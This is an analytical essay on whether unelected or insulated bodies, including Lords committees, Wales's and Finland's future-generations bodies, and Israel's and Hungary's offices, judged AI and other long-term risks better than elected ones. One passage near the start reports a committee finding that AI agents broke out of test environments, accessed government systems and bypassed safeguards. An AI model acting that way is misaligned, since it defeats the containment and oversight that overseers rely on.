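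Their reasons are easier to check. They expected language models to make existing crimes easier and cheaper before creating new kinds of danger, which has proved broadly right. They also described AI agents that could move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks, but said that none existed yet. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told them that language models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, but he would not say with certainty that fixing this would take more than twenty years.

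Less than three years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that AI agents had "broken out of test environments, accessed government systems, and bypassed safeguards". These incidents were not catastrophes, and *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, explains that experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. But the incidents weaken the peers' grounds for thinking it "highly likely" that no existential risk would materialise within a decade. That forecast runs to 2034 and could still prove correct, but it was too confident for a field in which AI could gain an ability it lacks within two or three years.

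Two Lords committees may have taken a similar view partly because they drew on the same expert. The 2018 report cited the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge for its statement about general AI, and he was the specialist adviser to the later inquiry. Relying on a leading expert is reasonable, but a body independent of voters can still depend heavily on a few people's judgement. British officials made a similar mistake when they let one view of pandemics shape their plans.

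Some peers have since become much more worried. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax warned of human extinction and said there might be only about five years to prevent it (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath led a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence. The minister replied that Britain would be safest if it led in developing and using AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Others were calmer, including Lord Ranger, who told the House that most experts expected general AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Hansard, 2026).

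MPs are divided too. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, but the government declined (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Since an elected politician proposed the ban and members of both Houses supported it, the campaign is not clear evidence that either House handles the risk better.

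### Finland, Wales and the risk register

Finland's Committee for the Future, whose members are elected MPs, took an early interest in new technology. Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* lists reports on radical technologies from 2014, 2016 and 2018, genetic engineering from 2020 and humanoid robots from 2025. The robot report covers developments as far ahead as the 2040s, a much longer horizon than the British peers used. Despite looking that far ahead, the committee has mostly studied how technologies might change society and the economy, rather than concentrating on the worst outcomes. Its 2014 report is titled *100 Opportunities for Finland and the World*. Its English-language publication list includes a 2013 report on "black swans", but none devoted to a catastrophe from AI or engineered organisms.

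Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, turned to AI later. None of the eleven main calls to action in his 2025 report was about AI or engineered biology, but the next annual report had a chapter on AI. He wants a pause on data centres, which might slow their construction in Wales but would do little to make models built elsewhere safer.

British officials first included AI in the National Risk Register in August 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. They listed it among the chronic risks, which they do not score, so a minister could not use the register to compare it with pandemic flu. AI appears again in the 2025 analysis of chronic risks. This category suits some of the dangers, such as gradual dependence on systems that nobody fully understands, but it is a poor fit for the sudden emergency that would follow if an AI system helped someone release a pathogen.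 The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recognised that AI could be both a chronic and an acute risk, and asked for a separate register of AI risks, ideally aligned with the National Security Risk Assessment.

### Were insulated bodies earlier or more effective?

The table includes one report by members of both Houses, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee's six MPs and six peers concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. They wanted developers, as well as the organisations that use AI, to have legal duties to prevent harm (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

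| Date and body | Do voters choose its members? | View of extreme risks | Main request or action | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018, Lords AI committee | No | Less pressing than "mundane" risks | Global summit by the end of 2019 | No such summit until 2023 |
| December 2021, Lords risk committee | No | Biological weapons a growing threat | New biological security strategy | Strategy in June 2023 |
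| August 2023, National Risk Register | No | AI a chronic risk, without a score | Listed AI for the first time | Analysis of chronic risks in July 2025 |
| November 2023, Sunak's government | Yes | AI could cause catastrophic harm | Summit and AI Safety Institute | Institute still operating in 2026 |
| December 2023, Lords weapons committee | No | AI should stay out of nuclear command | Definition of autonomous weapons | Government refused |
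| February 2024, Lords communications committee | No | Catastrophe unlikely by 2027, existential fears "exaggerated" | Mandatory safety tests | Gaps remained in November 2026 |
| April 2025, Welsh commissioner | No | Absent from the main conclusions | No main call to action on AI | AI chapter in the next annual report |
| 2025, Finnish committee | Yes | Not the main subject | Study of humanoid robots | No clear effect on policy |
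| September 2026, Joint Committee on Human Rights | Half of them | Not the main subject | Legal duties for developers | Government had two months to reply |
| November 2026, Commons business committee | Yes | Models advancing faster than risk management | Closing ten gaps in protection | Too early to judge |

Insulated bodies did not generally warn earlier. MPs reported on AI before peers did, and ministers recognised its catastrophic potential while the main Lords inquiry was still under way. Insulated bodies were not clearly more accurate either, since peers forecast familiar crimes best and extreme risks worst. Sunak's government seems to have been more effective, largely because a prime minister, unlike a peer or a commissioner, can spend public money and invite other governments to a summit.

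The comparison is a little unfair to the peers, because committees examine whatever subject the House gives them, and nobody asked the 2018 committee to estimate the chance of disaster. The peers also deserve credit for persistence. Tim Clement-Jones, who chaired the 2018 inquiry, later sat on the risk committee and was still raising the subject in January 2026. In Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he regretted that the government had never followed his committee's advice to hold an inquiry like Warnock's, which prepared the way for British regulation of embryo research. Few MPs can expect to follow one subject for so long, but his long tenure did not help him get that inquiry.

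### Slow reports on a fast technology

The Lords inquiry into language models began in July 2023 and reported in February 2024. Ministers replied in May, but peers did not debate the report until 21 November, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). By then, over sixteen months after the inquiry began, the government that had replied was out of office. The human rights inquiry, which Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* dates to July 2025, took fourteen months to report.

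The elected Commons committee was much faster, hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on 13 October 2026 and publishing its report on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) linked the inquiry to "another week of high-profile public friction over AI safety". Public attention seems to have made politicians act sooner on a future risk in this case, although it is supposed to distract them from such risks. That attention could fade just as quickly, as it did in New Orleans after Katrina.

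The table illustrates the effect of delay by showing how far AI would advance while different bodies did their work. It assumes that the length of task AI can complete doubles every six months.

| Period | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Commons committee, first hearing to report | 5 weeks | 15% |
| Lords language model inquiry, start to report | 7 months | About 2 times |
| The same inquiry, start to debate | 16 months | Over 6 times |
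| Welsh commissioner, one main report to the next | 4 years | 256 times |

The doubling time is an assumption, but any rapid growth has a similar effect. A four-year cycle works reasonably well for flood defences because the risk changes little between reports. An AI report on the same cycle would describe systems no longer in use. Finland's once-a-term reports have the same problem.

More frequent reports would help, though they would take more staff time. A standing body that tests each new model, like the AI Security Institute, is better suited to the problem. The Lords' proposal for agreed warning signs could make its findings more useful. Parliament could decide in advance what must happen when a model shows a specified ability, as American law does for banks that run short of capital, so that nobody would have to start an inquiry after the warning appeared. The hard part is choosing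 abilities that testers can measure reliably and companies cannot easily hide.

A short timeline also weakens the usual argument for insulation. If Lord Fairfax is right that only about five years remain, the danger falls within a single parliament, and ministers who neglect it may still be in office when it arrives. That would give them a selfish reason to act, but only if they believed the warning. When a danger is that close, an adviser's patience matters less than technical knowledge, access to the models and the power to intervene.

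## Why some insulated bodies were abolished or weakened

Israel and Hungary went further than Wales by each giving an office for future generations the power to delay official decisions. Each country let that power lapse or took it away before the office had a second head. The evidence for Koskimaa and Raunio's trade-off between influence and survival comes largely from these two cases, but both have other explanations too.

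### Israel's power to delay bills

In October 2000 Yosef Lapid, who led the small secular party Shinui, proposed a bill to give Israel a commissioner who would examine legislation on behalf of future generations. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed the bill in March 2001. The first commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee.

The law protected the post fairly well. Three MPs and three academics shortlisted candidates, who could not have been active in party politics in the previous two years. The commissioner served for five years, and the Speaker could dismiss him only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious criminal conviction.

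The Knesset sent Shoham every bill, and he picked out those with "particular relevance for future generations" in any of twelve areas, including health, the economy and technology. The committee handling the bill then had to invite him to its debate and agree on a date that gave him "reasonable time" to prepare. A summary of his opinion went to the full Knesset with the bill. He could also demand documents from ministries, councils and state companies, though ministers could refuse on grounds such as national security.

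The power to delay bills came from the words "reasonable time", for which the law set no maximum. A government with a crowded timetable and a fragile coalition can lose a bill if it has to wait. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports the World Future Council's view that this power amounted to an informal veto. The House of Lords can also delay bills, but the length of the delay is known in advance.

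Shoham rarely used the power, and then only behind the scenes. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes him saying that a commissioner who delayed bills risked "drawing antagonism from all sides".

The Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016) lists several projects in an account of its work posted online after it closed. After bad forecasts left Israel's pension funds in deficit, Shoham joined the committee that drew up a new pension law. He also promoted a bill to limit development along the Mediterranean coast. The Knesset passed a coastal protection law in 2004, but environmental groups had spent years campaigning for one, so it is hard to say how much he contributed.

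The main opposition came from MPs. Naama Teschner, a researcher at the Knesset, attributed the commission's end to its cost and to MPs' feeling that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One MP complained that it had failed to separate facts from moral judgements about "what is good and what is bad". The complaint had some basis, because the law required the commissioner to be guided only by professional considerations, and no professional standard can settle how many homes a country should give up to preserve its coast.

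When Shoham's term ended in 2006, nobody replaced him. The post could stay empty without the Knesset repealing the law. The law called for a new appointment at least thirty days before the old term ended, but only "if at all possible", and it did not let the outgoing commissioner stay on until a successor arrived.

The commission had also lost its sponsors. All six MPs who had proposed the law belonged to Shinui, which lost all its seats in the 2006 election. The commission might have survived its unpopularity if it still had a party to defend it.

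### Hungary's ombudsman becomes a deputy

Hungary's office began with a campaign by the environmental group Védegylet, which in 2000 published a draft law by László Sólyom, the former president of the Constitutional Court. *An Institution for a Sustainable Future* (Debisso and Szabó, 2021) reports that the parties showed little interest at first, so campaigners set up a "shadow" ombudsman that took up environmental cases and published annual reports. Two attempts to pass the law failed. By 2007 Sólyom was president of Hungary, and parliament approved the office almost unanimously. In May 2008 a two-thirds majority elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to a six-year term.

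Fülöp had 34 staff, mostly lawyers, while Shoham had four. Fülöp could investigate complaints, suspend administrative orders and take cases to the Constitutional Court. Suspension is especially useful in environmental disputes, because a court may take two years to overturn a permit to clear a forest, and by then the trees are gone. In one early case, Fülöp objected to a straw-burning power plant planned for Szerencs, in the Tokaj wine region. The developers never built it, though local winemakers had fought it too.

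In 2010 the right-wing party Fidesz and its ally won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to replace the constitution. From January 2012 the new system put the ombudsmen under a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, and Fülöp became one of two deputies. Kiss (2012) called the post "significantly downgraded" in *The End of a New Hope*. Fülöp resigned that September. *The Role of the Ombudsman* (AJBH), the Hungarian office's own history, attributes his departure to the merger.

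The deputy can still make public statements and speak to parliamentary committees, but only the Commissioner can open an investigation or petition the Constitutional Court. If the Commissioner refuses a deputy's request to do either, the next annual report must explain why. Debisso and Szabó say that no Commissioner had ever refused to investigate. They add that the deputy's mandate covers all the interests of future generations, while Fülöp's mainly covered the right to a healthy environment.

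Szabó held the deputy's post after Fülöp, and Debisso was an adviser at the Ministry of Justice, so they had reasons to defend the new arrangement. Still, the weaker office has had some success. In 2015 the Constitutional Court cited the deputy's opinion when it stopped a law that would have taken conservation land away from the national park authorities. In 2020 the court struck down parts of a law that put forest owners' interests ahead of conservation. But parliament had passed that law in 2017, and the deputy could only ask the Commissioner to challenge it in court.

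The Fidesz government may have weakened the office because it wanted fewer independent critics, rather than because the office was powerful. The same reforms merged or abolished all of Hungary's ombudsman offices, including those for minorities and data protection. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law by ending the data protection commissioner's term early, but no EU law required an independent office for future generations.

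### Does power shorten an office's life?

Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, compared eight independent offices for future generations, four of which had closed or lost their original form. He scored each office out of 21 for its formal capacity to influence decisions, based on its tools, the stages of policymaking it could reach, the branches of government it could approach and its legal basis.

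| Office | Score | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's ombudsman | 19 | 2008–2011 | Parliament turned the post into a deputy's |
| Israel's commissioner | 15 | 2001–2006 | Post left empty |
| Hungary's deputy commissioner | 13 | Since 2012 | Still operating |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | 12 | Since 2016 | Still operating |
| Canada's environment commissioner | Below 12 | Since 1996 | Still operating |
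| Malta's Guardian of Future Generations | Among the lowest | Since 2012 | Still operating |
| UK Sustainable Development Commission | Among the lowest | 2000–2011 | New government closed it, citing budget cuts |
| France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations | 6 | 1993–1995 | President resigned, post left empty |

The two strongest offices ended, which fits Koskimaa and Raunio's trade-off. But two of the weakest ended too, including the French council, which had so little power that it gave others hardly any reason to resent it. Its president, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, resigned in protest when France resumed nuclear weapons tests. *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (Kopča, 2024) also mentions New Zealand's Commission for the Future, a purely advisory body that lasted from 1977 to 1982.

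Rose concludes that offices survive best with moderate power, which is plausible, but eight cases are too few to establish it. He classifies the Israeli commissioner, the original Hungarian ombudsman and the Welsh commissioner as strong. If four of the eight offices were picked at random to end, the four would include at least two of these strong ones half the time. Hungary also appears twice, once as a failure and once as a survivor. Because a firm legal basis raises an office's score, the score partly measures how well protected the office is as well as how powerful it is.

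Two other patterns are at least as clear. All four offices ended around the time of a change of government, and the only two not based on an act of parliament, the British and French ones, both disappeared. A new government may close an office because it associates the office with the previous government, whatever the office's powers.

### Powerful bodies that have lasted

Central banks are much more powerful than any office for future generations, and many have lasted for decades. The Bank of England has set interest rates since 1997 under governments of both main parties. National auditors have also lasted, even though they can embarrass any minister. Israel has had a State Comptroller since 1949. Shoham's office did not last, although the law creating it used the Comptroller's list of bodies to decide who had to give him documents.

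The difference may be that people alive today would quickly notice the loss of a central bank or an auditor. If a government takes control of interest rates, investors may demand higher returns on its debt within days. Opposition parties use an auditor's reports to attack ministers, and expect their opponents to need auditing in future governments too. A commissioner for future generations has no comparable defenders, because the people who would lose most from the office's closure do not exist yet.

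An institution that is useful to powerful groups can still lose its independence. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. Hungary kept its central bank and audit office, but Fidesz chose one of its own politicians to run the audit office in 2010 and moved its economy minister to the central bank in 2013. Researchers who check only whether an institution still exists will miss this kind of weakening.

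An office for future generations can also gain security by being part of a body with stronger support. Canada's environment commissioner has worked within the Auditor General's office since the 1990s, and Hungary's deputy ombudsman for future generations has a similar arrangement. Both are less independent as a result, because they depend on a superior for staff and money.

### Who may speak for people not yet born?

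The Israeli MPs' complaints raised a question of principle as well as cost. Critics of these offices argue that officials need authority from the people they represent and must answer to them. Unborn people cannot appoint anyone or complain, and present voters did not choose the commissioner either, so the critics conclude that the office has no proper authority from anybody.

Defenders doubt that representation always requires consent. González-Ricoy compares future people to an unconscious patient, whose interests doctors may protect without consent. Sólyom similarly compared the ombudsman to a child's legal guardian. But future people, unlike a single patient, will disagree with one another. A nuclear power station might benefit people in 2080 and leave those in 2500 with the waste. The comparison works better for safe water or the prevention of catastrophe, which people in almost any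 period would want. It therefore supports a narrow mandate better than one covering the twelve policy areas in the Israeli law.

The political theorists Philip Pettit and Graham Smith answer the complaint about present voters. An elected legislature creates the office and can abolish it, so citizens are still in charge. Citizens may also have good reason to delegate if they know that their own politics favours the short term. This answer seems right, but the control that makes such an office legitimate also makes it fragile. The Knesset used that control when it let Shoham's office lapse. The power to abolish an office also protects only living people, so it does nothing for future people if the official neglects them.

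Anja Karnein worries that officials might use the unborn as an excuse to neglect their contemporaries. How much harm they could do this way depends on their powers. A commissioner who can suspend permits can stop people from getting homes or jobs, but one who can only publish reports cannot take money from a hospital. Some philosophers infer that purely advisory bodies need no special justification. González-Ricoy disagrees, because even an advisory body can waste public money or exceed its mandate.

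Defenders can also use his point that existing institutions need justifying too. A parliament that allows dangerous warming harms people who have no vote, and nobody authorised it to do that either. That is a good reason for reform, but it does not show that appointing an unelected official is the right reform. Parliament could instead vote for a binding target, as Britain did on emissions, and keep more of the decision for itself.

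The critics' case is strong against an official who can delay almost any bill for an unspecified time, but much weaker against one who can only require ministers to explain themselves in public.

### Proposals to make the offices last

One proposal is to write these offices into the constitution, preferably by referendum. Hungary's original ombudsman already had a constitutional basis, but a party with two-thirds of the seats could replace the whole constitution. A constitution that is harder to amend would offer more protection, but it would also limit later generations' freedom to choose their own institutions.

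Appointment by parliament, which a Senedd committee wants for the Welsh commissioner, would reduce ministers' influence but would not necessarily help the office survive. The Hungarian parliament elected Fülöp, and the Knesset's Speaker appointed Shoham with a committee's approval, but both parliaments later ended or weakened the offices.

Smith proposes making panels of randomly chosen citizens part of an office's work. Public involvement may give an office defenders, but Hungary's office had years of support from campaigners and still lost its powers. In Wales, more than 5,000 people took part in a national conversation in 2014 before the Welsh Act became law, according to The Good Lobby (2026). Averchenkova and colleagues report that people close to the commissioner think the conversation made the Act hard to reverse. They also cite a six-country survey in which over 75 percent of people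 supported institutions for future generations. But people are unlikely to defend an office they don't know about, and few of the citizens the Senedd committee consulted had heard of the Welsh Act.

Averchenkova and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from climate policy that would require governments to consider an office's advice at important stages and publicly explain any decision to reject it. This seems the best compromise, since elected politicians would still decide but could not quietly ignore the advice. A fixed time limit might also have made the Israeli power easier for MPs to accept.

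Laws should also prevent governments from closing an office by leaving it empty. A simple safeguard would be to let the outgoing official stay until a successor takes over, though this works only once somebody has filled the post. The Balearic Islands, for example, passed a law for future generations in 2023, but the commission it called for still did not exist by mid-2026.

The European Union has had a Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness since 2024, a senior political post rather than an independent watchdog. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, judged the first strategy on the subject, published in March 2026, largely symbolic, with plenty about dialogue and sharing good practice but no enforceable measures. Such a strategy gives opponents little reason to attack the post.

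Malta's guardians instead put pressure on their government by resigning in the office's early years, when it had too little money. The government then increased the office's budget and staff. This tactic depends on ministers being embarrassed by vacancies, which Israel's politicians evidently were not.
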